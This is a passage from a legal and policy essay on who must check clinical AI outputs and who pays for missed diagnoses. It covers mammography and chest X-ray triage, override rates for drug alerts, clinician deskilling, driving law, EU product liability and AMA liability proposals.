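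PRAIM is more useful for estimating the burden of checking every examination that AI tags as normal. In the AI group, the system gave this tag to 154,891 examinations, and radiologists found 20 cancers among them. They spent an average of 39 seconds on each examination, so reading all of them once would take about 1,680 hours, or 84 hours for each cancer found. German screening requires two readings. The checks also led to the recall of 1,905 women, nearly all of whom did not have cancer.

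Eisemann and colleagues calculated what would have happened if nobody had read the examinations tagged as normal. Compared with ordinary double reading, reading work would have fallen by 56.7% and recalls by 15.0%, while the detection rate would have been 16.7% higher. However, a careful reader might find more than the 20 cancers. Among 107,164 examinations with the same tag in the control group, radiologists found 25 cancers, nearly twice the rate. The difference could be due to chance or the radiologists' choice of cases, but it could also be due to radiologists looking less closely at examinations with a "normal" tag.

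### How a system decides what to refer

PRAIM's approach is called decision referral. The AI system handles the cases in which it is confident and leaves the rest to a clinician. It works in three steps:

1. The system gives each case a score, in PRAIM a number from 0 (least suspicious) to 1 (most suspicious).
2. Before putting the system into use, its developers run it on old cases with known outcomes and choose one threshold for "confidently normal" and another for "confidently suspicious".
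3. In use, the system classifies new cases below the lower threshold as normal, raises an alert above the upper one, and makes no prediction for the cases in between.

The choice of threshold determines both how much work the system saves and how many errors it lets through. Suppose a hospital tests a system on 10,000 old films. With a strict threshold, the system clears 3,000 films and misses two tumours. With a looser one, it clears 5,000 and misses ten. The looser threshold saves 2,000 more readings but misses eight more tumours, or one for every 250 extra readings saved. Radiologists can't catch these tumours because they don't read the films the system clears, so the hospital has to decide whether the misses are acceptable before using the system on patients.

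*Artificial intelligence in breast cancer imaging* describes a mammography study in which a low threshold reduced the reading work by 17% but also excluded 1% of the examinations with cancer. *Using AI to identify unremarkable chest radiographs for automatic reporting* found that one commercial system could clear between 24.5% and 52.7% of unremarkable chest X-rays, depending only on the threshold, while still catching at least 98% of the others.

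A threshold set on past cases may work differently on new ones. MASAI's highest score should have covered about 10% of examinations but covered 7.2%. An update can also change what a score means. When the Transpara study compared the version used in MASAI with a newer one, the share of screen-detected cancers with the top score rose from 87.1% to 93.5%, while the share of interval cancers with that score stayed about the same. A hospital that installs an update therefore needs to test its referral rule again.

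Another weakness of a confidence score is that it doesn't reflect how well the clinician would do. If the system is unsure about a film that is just as hard for a radiologist, referring it gains nothing. Learning-to-defer methods use past cases with a known AI score, clinician's decision and true outcome to estimate whether the AI or the clinician is more likely to be right at each score. They refer a case only if the clinician is. Dvijotham, Winkens and colleagues (2023), in *Enhancing the reliability and accuracy of AI-enabled diagnosis via complementarity-driven deferral to clinicians*, tested such a method on old British mammograms. Compared with double reading, it produced 25% fewer false alarms and reduced clinicians' workload by 66%, with the same rate of missed cancers. These results were calculated from stored cases, and the method assumes that clinicians will remain as good as they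 were in those cases.

### Chest X-rays that no radiologist reads

Mammography programmes can remove one of their two readers, but most chest X-rays have only one reader. The latest large British test is a silent trial, in which clinicians do not act on the AI system's results. Storey, Chung and colleagues (2026), in *AI Triage of Normal Chest Radiographs*, ran a commercial system on 63,083 chest X-rays at five NHS hospital sites over 12 months. The system classified 20% of them as normal. Experts who reviewed the disagreements between the system and the radiologists' reports found 31 clinically significant misses.

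Storey and colleagues report a miss rate of 0.05% of all films, including the 80% that a radiologist would still read. Among the 12,422 films that the system called normal, the rate was about 0.25%, or one in 400. A patient whose film was cleared should be told the second figure. The true rate could be higher, because the experts reviewed only films on which the system and the radiologist disagreed, so a film counted as correctly cleared if both missed a tumour.

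The error rate also depends on the denominator in an earlier British study, *Real-World Performance of Autonomously Reporting Normal Chest Radiographs in NHS Trusts* (2023). Its system, too, classified 20% of films as normal. It was wrong about 36 of them, which is 0.77% of all films but about 4% of those it classified as normal. Auditing radiologists considered none of the 36 errors clinically significant, so the rate depends on the definition of an error as well.

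Results from other countries vary even more. The figures in the table come from a review by Vasilev and colleagues. The studies tested different systems on different groups of people, so differences between rows do not show the effect of the threshold alone.

| Place | Films cleared by the AI | Share of abnormal films missed | Errors among cleared films |
|---|---|---|---|
| British hospitals | 15.0% | 0.4% | 1 in 45 |
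| South Korean health screening | 42.9% | 2.8% | 1 in 140 |
| Moscow, preventive X-rays | 54.8% | 0.1% | 1 in 1,090 |
| UAE visa screening | 71.5% | 3.8% | 1 in 1,250 |
| India | 99.8% | 33% | 1 in 1,000 |

The Indian system missed a third of all abnormal films, yet the error rate among its cleared films was almost as low as in Moscow. Only about three films in 1,000 were abnormal, so even a system that cleared everything would have been right 99.7% of the time. A hospital that knows only the error rate among cleared films could therefore buy a poor system, so it also needs to know what share of the abnormal films the system catches.

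The Moscow figures come from live use, but they include no false alarms, because all 260,058 films that the system did not clear are counted as truly abnormal. That would mean 45% of people having a preventive X-ray had an abnormality, whereas the review itself puts the usual figure between 1% and 20%. If 10% of the films were abnormal, the 290 misses would be 0.5% of them, about five times the share in the table. The number of missed films is more informative here than the reported accuracy.

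Radiologists also miss findings, so a fair test compares the AI's misses with theirs. In the study that varied the threshold for unremarkable chest X-rays, the AI made no more critical misses than the radiology reports when it was set to catch at least 95.4% of abnormal films. According to Nash and colleagues, the European Union has already approved one system, made by Oxipit, to report on its own chest X-rays that show no abnormalities. They point out that such a system ends the ordinary audit in which hospitals look for discrepancies between reports, because there is no radiologist's report to compare. They cite a survey in which 80% of respondents supported AI in radiology but only 5% supported autonomous AI.

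### Warnings that clinicians dismiss

Radiologists in PRAIM saw a safety-net alert on fewer than one examination in 100 and accepted about half. Doctors who prescribe drugs by computer see warnings far more often. Most of the software that issues these warnings applies fixed rules and is not AI in the modern sense, but hospitals have used it for decades and have detailed records of the warnings doctors overrode.

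*Overrides of medication-related clinical decision support alerts in outpatients* (Nanji, Slight and colleagues, 2014) reports that clinicians at a large American health centre overrode 52.6% of 157,483 alerts. The researchers reviewed a sample of patient records and judged that about 53% of the overrides were appropriate. If the sample was typical, clinicians wrongly dismissed about one alert in four.

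The share of overrides that were appropriate varied widely by type of alert. Clinicians overrode 77.4% of allergy warnings and 78.0% of recommendations to adjust a drug for poor kidney function, but 92% of the allergy overrides were appropriate, compared with 12% of the kidney overrides. Many allergy warnings are probably out of date or concern a drug the patient has taken safely before, and a doctor who learns to click past them may click past the kidney warning as well. An override rate is therefore very weak evidence of whether clinicians are careless. To judge that, a court or regulator would have to look at the patients' records.

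Hospitals have tried interrupting doctors less often. In *Improving acceptance of computerized prescribing alerts in ambulatory care* (2006), Shah and colleagues let only the more serious alerts interrupt the prescriber, which made 71% of alerts non-interruptive. Clinicians accepted 67% of the interruptive alerts. In *Tiering drug–drug interaction alerts by severity increases compliance rates* (2009), Paterno and colleagues compared two hospitals that used the same list of drug interactions. One sorted its alerts by severity, and the other showed them all in the same way. Clinicians accepted 29% of moderately severe alerts at the first hospital and 10% at the second. For the most severe alerts, the rates were 100% and 34%, but the first hospital's software required clinicians to accept these alerts before continuing, so this difference is not evidence of better attention.

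Neither study randomly assigned clinicians, and accepting a warning does not necessarily improve the patient's outcome. The results still suggest that adding more warnings is a poor way to fulfil a duty to monitor. A hospital that turns on every alert can prove that its software warned the doctor, but the doctor will find it harder to notice the warning that matters.

### Whether overseers keep their skill

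A doctor can override a system only if she can still recognise the problem herself. *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues, *The Lancet Gastroenterology & Hepatology*, 2025) studied this at four Polish centres that had introduced AI to point out possible growths during colonoscopies. It compared colonoscopies done without AI in the three months before the introduction and the three months after. Doctors found at least one adenoma, a growth that can turn into cancer, in 28.4% of 795 patients before and 22.4% of 648 patients after. All 19 doctors had done more than 2,000 colonoscopies each.

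The drop of six percentage points has an uncertainty range of 1.6 to 10.5, so it is unlikely to be chance, but it may have causes other than lost skill. The study compared different patients at different times, and no similar group of doctors worked without AI throughout. The number of colonoscopies in the three months also rose from 795 to 1,382, counting those done with AI, so the doctors may have been more rushed or tired. The strongest sign of another cause is that doctors found adenomas in only 25.3% of the colonoscopies they did with AI, a lower rate than they had before without it. Since AI normally helps doctors find more adenomas, the later patients may have had fewer of them, or working conditions may have been worse. Three months is also a short time for experts to lose a skill, though long enough to get used to waiting for the computer to point something out.

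MASAI provides slight evidence of the opposite effect. Cancer detection with AI was 20% higher than without it among the first 80,000 women and 29% higher in the whole trial. Hernström and colleagues think the rise from 20% to 29% may reflect radiologists learning to work with the system. Doctors could be getting better at working with AI while getting worse at working without it. In that case, ordinary performance figures would show only the improvement.

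A duty to monitor an AI system may last for decades, so it may also fall on people who trained after the system arrived. A radiologist who trained before AI has read tens of thousands of normal films, while one who starts after her hospital delegates those films may never do so. The law could hold both responsible for overriding the system, but only the first would have had the practice. Nash and colleagues suggest giving trainees a selected set of normal films or letting them reread films that the AI has cleared. The random sample that a hospital reads to monitor its error rate could serve the same purpose without adding to the films it reads. That sample would contain very few missed tumours, however, so the hospital would also need to test its radiologists on old films with known errors to detect a loss of skill before a patient is harmed.

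### Approving and interrupting coding agents

Software developers face a similar problem with coding agents, AI systems that write and run code on their own, because the agents can write code faster than a person can read it. *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (Anthropic, 2026) reports how people supervise Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent. New users let the agent carry out all its actions without asking for approval in about 20% of sessions, and experienced users in over 40%. Experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in about 9% of turns compared with 5% for new users.

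A plausible explanation is that experienced users stop approving every step and instead watch for signs of trouble. Under a rule that required approval of each action, this would count as less oversight, even though these users intervene more. The data come from the company's own product and do not show whether the interruptions were justified or whether users noticed the most serious errors. Experienced users may also give the agent harder tasks, which need more correction.

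The comparison with medicine has limits. A developer can run automatic tests on code, try it on a copy of the system and undo a change that fails. No comparable test checks an X-ray report before the patient goes home, and a radiologist who is not looking at a cleared film gets no sign of trouble. Watching and interrupting therefore work best where errors show up quickly and are easy to reverse.

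### Field data as evidence of what the law should require

A hospital that followed the MASAI rule could use the trial in its defence if a single reader missed a cancer. In England, the trial, which randomised over 100,000 women, would be strong evidence that the practice has the logical basis that *Bolitho* requires. Professional support is growing too. *European Cancer Prevention Organization on cancer screening*, a paper by an expert panel, says the trial confirms the role of AI-supported reading in the future of screening. The defence would be weaker if the hospital used a different system or threshold, or served a very different population, unless it had tested the rule on its own patients.

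The trial would be less helpful in deciding whether the radiologist herself was negligent. It compares the average results of two ways of organising screening, and a radiologist can read one woman's mammogram carelessly even when average results are good. The trial also does not isolate what the remaining human reader contributed, because radiologists had fewer colleagues reading the same films but also received risk scores and marks. To measure that contribution directly, researchers would have to leave some films unread by a human and follow the patients, which UK radiation rules currently prevent for chest X-rays.

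Even with perfect data, someone would have to decide whether rechecking films is worth the time. According to PRAIM, a second look at films tagged as normal takes about 84 hours of reading for each cancer found, not counting the second reader or the women recalled unnecessarily. In a country with plenty of radiologists, a court might reasonably expect a hospital to spend that time. Where patients wait a month for someone to read an X-ray, the same 84 hours could go to films that are much more likely to show a tumour.

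## Legal rules that limit the duty to monitor

A hospital that wants its radiologists to skip some films needs to know beforehand that a court will accept this. Legislators, scholars and professional bodies have written or proposed several rules that could give it that assurance. The table shows how each rule would apply to the missed tumour.

| Rule | Who looks at a film the system has cleared? | Who pays if it shows a tumour? |
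|---|---|---|
| No duty to monitor an autonomous system | Nobody | The producer, if the system was defective |
| Duty to stay alert | A radiologist, but only after a warning or an obvious sign of trouble | The hospital or its insurer, if medicine copies driving law in full |
| Duty on the hospital | A radiologist, for selected and sampled films | The hospital, if it fell short of the required care |
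| Liability on the producer | Whoever the hospital chooses | The producer |
| Protection for the doctor | The doctor, with less to fear from a claim | The producer, the hospital or a public fund |
| Review that shrinks with evidence | A radiologist for every film at first, and later only for a sample | Whoever the permit or contract names |

### Systems that may work unwatched

Buiten and colleagues would not require a hospital to monitor a system that it can reasonably expect to work entirely by itself. It is hard to know when that expectation is reasonable. A vendor may promise autonomy in a sales brochure but use the manual to tell doctors to check everything, and few people read long lists of warnings.

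One proposal is to give AI systems "autonomy labels", modelled on the EU's energy labels for household appliances. A label would show how much supervision a system needs, and courts could use it to divide responsibility between the system's producer and its users. The labels could be aligned with certification and other safety rules.

A label on the X-ray system might allow it to report normal films of adults without a human reading them, but not films of children or of patients who have had chest surgery. If the patient with the missed tumour was an adult who had never had chest surgery, the hospital had no duty to look at her film, and she would have to claim against the producer. If the hospital had used the system on a child, it would be at fault for going beyond the label.

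Buiten and colleagues concede that if more autonomy brings more liability, producers may avoid developing more autonomous systems, even where these would be safer than semi-autonomous ones that need a human at crucial moments. The producer of a very accurate X-ray system might then ask for a label that requires a human to read every film, and the hospital would save no reading time. Producers would still have some commercial incentive to offer more autonomy, because a hospital should be willing to pay more for a system it does not have to watch. A regulator could also set the autonomy level from test results instead of letting the producer choose it.

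### What driving law allows

Germany has had a more cautious rule for drivers since 2017. Section 1b of its Road Traffic Act lets a driver turn away from the traffic and the controls while an approved automated driving function is on. But she must stay alert enough to take over without delay if the car prompts her to, or if she notices, or should notice from obvious circumstances, that the conditions for using the function no longer exist. The Act also requires the car to prompt her with enough time to take over, and to record when control passes between driver and system so that a court can tell which was driving.

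The UK's Automated Vehicles Act 2024 protects the "user-in-charge", the person in a self-driving car who could take control of it. She is not criminally liable for how the car drives itself, for example if it runs a red light. The company that obtained the car's authorisation is accountable to the regulator instead. She must still insure the car, and she loses the protection if she doesn't take over within the time allowed after the car signals her to. The Act also makes it an offence to market an unauthorised vehicle in a way that could confuse people about whether it can drive itself. An autonomy label for medical software would need a similar rule against misleading marketing.

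Both countries pair the driver's freedom with a way to compensate victims. In Germany, the vehicle's keeper is liable even when not at fault and must carry insurance. In Britain, under a 2018 statute, if a car causes an accident while driving itself, its insurer pays the victim and can then try to recover the money from whoever was responsible.

One American case shows how a court treated someone whose job was to keep watching. In March 2018 a self-driving Uber test car killed Elaine Herzberg as she pushed her bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. The safety driver, Rafaela Vasquez, had been looking at her phone. Federal investigators found that the car had detected Herzberg 5.6 seconds before the impact but never classified her as a pedestrian. They blamed the crash mainly on Vasquez's inattention, but also criticised Uber for supervising its drivers poorly and doing too little about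 their growing complacency. Prosecutors did not charge Uber. Vasquez pleaded guilty to endangerment in 2023 and received three years' probation.

In the other case, a Tesla driver in Florida dropped his phone and reached for it while using Autopilot, which requires the driver's constant attention. The car crossed a junction and struck a parked vehicle, killing Naibel Benavides and badly injuring Dillon Angulo. In August 2025 a federal jury in Miami held the driver 67% responsible and Tesla 33%. It ordered Tesla to pay about $243 million, including $200 million in punitive damages. The victims' lawyers had argued that Tesla oversold the system and let drivers use it on roads it was not designed for. Tesla blamed the driver alone, because he had his foot on the accelerator, and said it would appeal.

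The German and British protections would not have covered either driver, since neither car was approved to drive without supervision. Both drivers had to watch a system that seldom needed help, a duty that doctors also have under many manuals for medical AI. In the Uber case, the criminal blame fell on the person who stopped watching, while the Florida jury also held the producer responsible. A radiologist who signs hundreds of correct AI reports and then fails to catch a wrong one is in a position similar to the safety driver's, although she is far less likely to face a criminal charge.

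#### Does the driving rule fit medicine?

Section 1b translates fairly easily into a rule for radiologists. A radiologist could ignore films the system had cleared and spend her time on others, but would have to step in if the system referred a film to her or if something obvious showed that it was working outside its proper conditions. Such signs might include a new X-ray machine, a request form that mentions coughing up blood, or a child's film in a system meant for adults. This duty would preserve most of the time saved, and it would require the kind of reaction to visible warnings that clinicians managed best in experiments.

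The rule does little to help the patient in the X-ray case, because nothing would have prompted the radiologist to look at the patient's film. By contrast, a driver whose car misjudges a bend without warning can at least feel the car drift and look up.

That is a strong reason not to copy only the part of the rule that frees the driver from watching. German law lets drivers look away partly because crash victims can claim against the vehicle's keeper without proving that anyone was careless. A patient in England has no such claim against the hospital. If Parliament gave radiologists the same freedom and changed nothing else, an undetected error could harm a patient without anyone having breached a duty. To copy the driving rule fairly, Parliament would also have to make the hospital or its insurer pay first.

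### Duties on the hospital

Another approach gives the main duty to the hospital, which decides what to buy, how to use it and how many radiologists to employ. The hospital would be responsible for validation, aggregate monitoring and selective review, and the radiologist would answer only for the films she receives. Phillips similarly argues that doctors could reasonably refuse to evaluate AI products, but that someone in the hospital's procurement team surely owes doctor and patient a duty to assess the tool and arrange continuous monitoring.

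A court would still have to decide how much testing and sampling is enough. In *Whose Robot Is It Anyway?*, Rachum-Twaig proposes that the law define the required care in advance, because he doubts that courts can work out the right level for systems that behave unforeseeably. Designers, operators and end-users could have predetermined duties such as monitoring, building in emergency brakes, and providing continuing support with software patches. A party that failed its duty would be liable on the basis of presumed negligence. If it met the duty, it would be immune from certain claims, such as product liability, and the injured person would have to prove negligence in the ordinary way. He calls these rules "quasi-safe harbors" because they give strong but incomplete protection.

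For the X-ray system, the monitoring duty could consist of a sample size and a stopping point. At the East Kent error rate, rereading 2,000 of the 20,000 films that a system clears in a year should turn up about 15 errors. If the hospital had to suspend the system after 25, it would suspend an unchanged system in fewer than 2% of years and catch a doubling of the error rate about 87% of the time. These figures assume that the radiologists recognise every error in the sample, so a real rule would need careful readers or more films. The emergency brake would be the power to send every film back to a human reader, which the hospital could use only if it had enough staff to read about 385 extra films a week.

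According to Bettelheim (2026), in *Doctors want liability shield from AI mistakes*, hospitals generally want developers and vendors to monitor how well AI systems perform, because the "black box" nature of many systems makes flaws hard to identify. That difficulty is a good reason for producers to explain and repair errors, but a weaker reason for hospitals not to count them, since a radiologist can compare an AI report with the film without knowing how the system reached its answer. Producers also cannot see a hospital's films unless the hospital shares them. AdvaMed, the device makers' trade group, has urged the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) to avoid monitoring requirements that add burdens regardless of a product's actual risk. Monitoring a sample whose size rises with the error rate and the severity of the possible harm would address much of that concern.

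A safe harbour protects the hospital when a patient most needs compensation. If the hospital tested the system, read its sample and stayed below the stopping point, the patient must prove negligence by an institution that did everything the rule required. A safe harbour therefore works better with a rule that makes someone else pay for the remaining errors. Producers are the obvious candidates, as in Guerra and colleagues' residual-liability proposal.

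In *Machines Without Principals* (2014), the law professor David Vladeck suggested a different way to help her. He proposed treating the companies that jointly build a driverless car as a common enterprise. Each would be liable to the victim for the full loss, and the victim would not have to work out whose component had failed. If legislators extended the idea to medicine, the group could include the hospital, the software company and the maker of the X-ray machine. The patient could claim from any of them, and they would divide the cost among themselves.

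The objection is that a careful hospital might pay for a careless producer's mistake, and that each member may take too little care if it expects to bear only part of the cost. Contracts could partly correct this by dividing the cost according to who controls each risk, though the law might have to set the shares where a hospital has too little bargaining power.

KFF's *Rules Governing Human Oversight of AI in Health Care* (2026) reports that a new California law will require health facilities, from January 2027, to ensure that clinicians keep their independent judgment when they use clinical AI tools. If the state interprets this as a ban on pressing doctors to accept AI outputs, a hospital can comply and still let the system clear films on its own. If the law instead requires a doctor to form her own view of every film, the hospital saves no reading time.

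### Liability on the producer

#### The revised Product Liability Directive

The EU's 1985 Product Liability Directive made producers strictly liable for defective products but left it unclear whether stand-alone software was a product. The 2024 revision expressly includes software and AI systems. Member states have until 9 December 2026 to write it into national law, and it covers products that reach the market after that date. A patient harmed by an X-ray system sold in 2025 would therefore normally still rely on the old rules. A substantially modified product can count as a new one, which matters for software that producers keep updating.

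Under the revised directive the patient must show that the system was defective and that the defect caused her injury. Several provisions help her:

- A court can order the producer to disclose relevant evidence, and can presume a defect if the producer refuses.
- If technical complexity makes proof excessively difficult, the court can presume the defect or the causal link once she has shown that it is likely.
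- The producer stays responsible for defects that arise after the sale from its own updates, or from its failure to supply safety updates.
- The producer cannot use a contract to exclude its liability to her.

Under another provision, the producer can no longer reduce its liability to the patient on the ground that a third party's act or omission also contributed to the harm. If the system was defective and the radiologist missed the tumour but should have noticed it, the patient can still recover her full loss from the producer. The producer may then seek a contribution from the hospital under national law.

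The patient's main difficulty is proving that the system was "defective". A system that wrongly clears one film in 1,090 will miss some tumours even when it works as intended. Buiten and colleagues argue that courts should ask whether the error rate across all systems running the same algorithm is acceptable. They reject treating every harm as proof of a defect, because producers would then pay for all the damage their systems do without being rewarded for the wider benefits, and because waiting for nearly perfect AI may do more harm than tolerating some failures.

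They also warn against comparing a single AI error with what a careful person would have done, because an AI system may make mistakes that any human would avoid and still make far fewer in total. Under this approach, a patient in the X-ray case might receive no compensation for a missed tumour that was obvious to the eye, because the system misses fewer tumours than radiologists do. This result may be efficient, but she would find it hard to accept. A court could soften it by asking whether the producer could reasonably have prevented that type of error.

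Shifting liability to the producer can also weaken the operator's incentive to check, as the economic models predict. The producer's right to seek a contribution from the hospital restores some of that incentive, but only if the courts have a clear idea of what the hospital should have checked. Producer liability therefore still depends on a workable rule about what hospitals must check.

#### The abandoned directive on AI liability

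In 2022 the European Commission proposed an AI Liability Directive for fault-based claims, including claims against operators. It would have let a court presume that an operator's fault, such as failing to use or monitor the AI system according to its instructions, had caused the system's harmful output or its failure to produce an output. If the X-ray patient had shown that the hospital did not monitor the system, the patient could more easily have established that this led to the missed tumour. The hospital could have rebutted the presumption.

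The Commission withdrew the proposal in 2025. A patient who blames the hospital must therefore prove fault and causation under national rules that vary by country, while her claim against the producer will follow largely the same rules across the EU. This gives her lawyers a reason to sue the producer first. The hospital's monitoring records also matter more, because without a presumption they may be the only evidence of what went wrong.

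The gap is wider in England, where strict product liability may not cover stand-alone software. Phillips sees the appeal of strict liability but defends negligence because it is flexible. A court can examine everyone in the supply chain, and could blame both a hospital that introduced a tool irresponsibly and a manufacturer that exaggerated what it could do. That flexibility helps least when a tumour was missed even though everyone behaved reasonably.

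#### Producers who accept liability

Some producers have accepted liability without a statute requiring it. The American company Digital Diagnostics makes LumineticsCore, a system that examines photographs of the retina for diabetic eye disease. In 2018 it became the first autonomous diagnostic AI system that the FDA authorised. Staff in an ordinary clinic take the photographs, and the system recommends either referring the patient to an eye specialist or testing again in a year. No doctor has to interpret the images. The company accepts liability for the system's diagnostic errors and carries malpractice insurance. In the trial behind the authorisation, the system detected about 87% of patients with the disease and correctly cleared about 91% of those without it.

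Here the clinic gets the full benefit of delegating, and the patient can seek compensation from an insured company. A producer would find it harder to make the same promise for chest X-rays. LumineticsCore looks for one disease in people already known to have diabetes, while a chest X-ray can show tumours, infections, fractures, heart disease and much else. A producer whose system called an X-ray normal would be accepting liability for any of these conditions it had missed.

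To illustrate the cost with invented figures, suppose a system clears 20,000 films a year and is wrong about one in 400. If a tenth of those errors lead to a claim, and each claim costs £200,000, the producer would pay £1 million a year, or £50 per cleared film. With one error in 1,090, the cost would fall to about £18 per film. These amounts might make the system too expensive. But the hospital could also use the price to judge the system's accuracy, which it could otherwise do only by testing, because a producer with the lower error rate could offer the same promise for £32 less per film.

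American contracts can instead shift liability away from developers. Bettelheim describes a wrongful-death case in Alabama over a tool that screened for heart abnormalities. The developer escaped liability because its licence agreement left final medical decisions to doctors. The clause had much the same effect as a duty on the doctor to catch every error, whether or not she could.

### Protection for the doctor

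In late October 2026, the American Medical Association (AMA), the largest organisation of doctors in the United States, published a liability framework. *AMA lays out who should be liable when clinical AI harms patients* (Bruce, 2026) reports that the framework splits responsibility among physicians, developers and health systems, and criticises vendors' indemnification clauses. These clauses make the customer cover the vendor's losses from a claim, so a hospital could end up paying for a faulty product even after the patient had successfully sued its producer. *AI vendors, health systems join physicians in liability for clinical AI* (Vaidya, 2026) summarises the argument that physicians shouldn't have to stand between clinical AI and patient harm when so much of the AI's development and use is outside their control.

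In November the AMA called for federal and state legislation that, according to Bettelheim, would protect physicians from liability when an AI product they used as intended injures a patient. AI companies would have to carry adequate liability insurance and disclose their products' limitations and performance. Hospitals, insurers and vendors that require the use of a particular product would be responsible for harmful errors that result. NewsBreak's *AMA Seeks Legal Protection for Doctors Who Reject AI Advice* adds that the policy, adopted on 9 November, would protect doctors who choose not to use an AI tool or decline to follow its recommendation.

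Together, these protections would make doctors less afraid of being sued for following or overriding an AI system. That fear is one reason doctors practice defensive medicine.

How they would apply to the missed tumour depends on the phrase "as intended". If the manual allows the system to clear films without a reader, the doctor used it as intended and the producer pays. If the manual requires her to examine every film and she only glanced at this one, she did not use it as intended and loses the protection. Producers already write manuals with that requirement, so the new law could leave doctors no better protected than they are now unless it also limited what a manual may require. The AMA's demand that whoever requires a tool should answer for it would help her, because a hospital that routes every film through the system and allows a few seconds for each would have to take responsibility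 for the result.

The protection for doctors who reject AI advice can leave patients without compensation. Suppose the system correctly marks a tumour and the radiologist dismisses the mark without a good reason. The producer would not be liable, because the product had no defect. If the law also protects the radiologist, the patient may have nobody to sue. Under a narrower rule, disagreeing with an AI system would not in itself be evidence of negligence, but a court could still consider whether the doctor read the film competently.

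Medical Protection, the British organisation whose June 2026 paper warned that doctors could become the "liability sink", also wants the law changed. It is concerned about AI scribes, automated documentation and triage algorithms as well as diagnosis. Both organisations speak for doctors, and Medical Protection also defends them against claims, so each has an interest in shifting liability to others. Their description of the problem fits the experiments in which even trained doctors missed many faulty outputs. But patients are not necessarily better off suing the producer. As Phillips points out, the producer may be in another country or insolvent, and the patient had no choice about whether the hospital used its tool. The AMA's insurance requirement would help more when the producer is insolvent than when it is in another country.

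The AMA has also asked for more human oversight. According to TechTarget's *AMA takes aim at AI prior auth*, it adopted policies at its annual meeting earlier in 2026 to keep AI under physicians' supervision, and its chief executive, John Whyte, said there must always be "meaningful physician oversight". Doctors can want authority over a decision without wanting liability for the AI's part in it. But a legislator who grants them that authority has reason to ask how much of the case for limiting their liability remains, since a doctor who insists on deciding can expect to answer for decisions that were really hers.

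#### Compensation without fault

A no-fault scheme would end the argument over who should pay. In New Zealand, which has had one since 1974, a public body compensates people for accidental injuries, including many from medical treatment, and in return they generally cannot sue for compensatory damages. Holm, Stanton and Bartlett argue that AI strengthens the case for such a scheme in health care, because it makes fault harder to prove and can cause careful clinicians to make mistakes.

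Under such a scheme, the patient with the missed tumour would not need to prove how long the radiologist looked at the film or what the algorithm did with it. The radiologist could say openly that she had relied on the system, which would make errors easier to study. The hospital would decide how much to check, subject to its regulator's requirements.

The missed diagnosis delayed treatment of the tumour but did not cause it, so the scheme's administrators would still have to decide how much worse the delay had made the patient's condition. They would also have to decide whether to compensate every patient whose tumour someone could have seen earlier, or only those whose tumour a competent reader would have found. The second choice would bring back much of the inquiry into fault.

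Critics also object that hospitals and producers will take less care if a public fund pays. The fund could charge them according to their error rates, as insurers do, and regulators could still discipline careless professionals. Rachum-Twaig is sceptical about this pricing, because the risks of AI are hard to assess in advance and producers work across borders. Sampling would give a fund usable error rates for chest X-rays, but a new type of system would have no record to base a charge on.

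### Review that shrinks as evidence grows

All these rules require a decision about how much checking is enough, and the right amount may change as people learn how well a system performs. The AMA accepted this in a separate framework on 13 October 2026, for AI that carries out clinical functions with some independence. Kallur, in *American Medical Association Releases AI Governance Framework*, quotes its central principle, that clinical authority "should be earned through evidence and maintained through demonstrated performance". Under the framework, health care providers should establish what the system does, what evidence supports it and what happens if it fails, then define what it may do and under whose oversight. They should keep reviewing the evidence and the oversight, and assign accountability according to each participant's control, knowledge of the risks and ability to prevent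 harm. The framework is not binding, but KFF reports that the AMA says it will guide its work on liability, licensing and regulation.

Utah began testing this with prescriptions in January 2026. Under an agreement with the state that relaxes some of the usual rules, the company Doctronic uses an AI system to renew prescriptions for patients with chronic conditions. The pilot covers about 190 common medicines and excludes higher-risk ones such as opioids. Doctors check the first 250 renewals in each class of medicine before they take effect. After that, the system can renew medicines in that class without a doctor's approval, but it refers uncertain cases to a doctor. The company took out malpractice insurance for the system.

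Doctors check only 250 renewals, so the work of checking is limited and the gain from delegating grows with every further renewal. But if they find no errors in those 250 cases, the true error rate could still be as high as about 1.2%. That may be acceptable for renewing a blood-pressure drug that the patient has taken for years, since a doctor originally chose it and the patient can report side effects.

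It would be far too little for chest X-rays. A hospital that reread the first 250 cleared films would have about a one-in-seven chance of finding no errors at the East Kent rate, and about a four-in-five chance at the Moscow rate. To be reasonably sure that the rate was below one in 1,000, it would need roughly 3,000 cleared films without an error. Even a system with the Moscow rate would pass that test only about 6% of the time, so a sensible rule would use more films and allow a few errors.

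The hospital can collect such evidence without putting patients at risk by first running the system in a silent trial. Radiologists should give their answers without seeing the system's. Otherwise they may sometimes agree with it because of automation bias, and the hospital would reduce its checking based on answers from radiologists who had already stopped looking closely. Even the large trial at five NHS hospital sites left considerable uncertainty. It found about one significant miss in 400 cleared films, but the true rate could plausibly be anywhere between about one in 280 and one in 590.

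Any reduction in review also has to be reversible, because software updates and new equipment make the old evidence less reliable. The policies that TechTarget describes include suitable triggers for reconsidering it: audits after significant changes to a model, its training data or the clinical guidelines, and a comprehensive review every year. A hospital that has cut radiologists' posts in response to the savings may be unable to return to full review when an audit goes badly. A regulator could require the hospital to keep some reading capacity in reserve, though this would give up part of the gain.

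Public opinion may also slow the process. KFF reports new polling in which more adults are open to AI in health care if a human does a final review. A hospital that ended the review for cleared films would have to explain to patients why it considered this safe. Evidence of errors also arrives late. A missed tumour can stay hidden for a year or more, whereas a patient on the wrong dose may notice within weeks. If the hospital relaxed its checks every few months, it could reach the last stage before the errors from the first were found. It should therefore compare its cleared films with later cancer diagnoses before each step.
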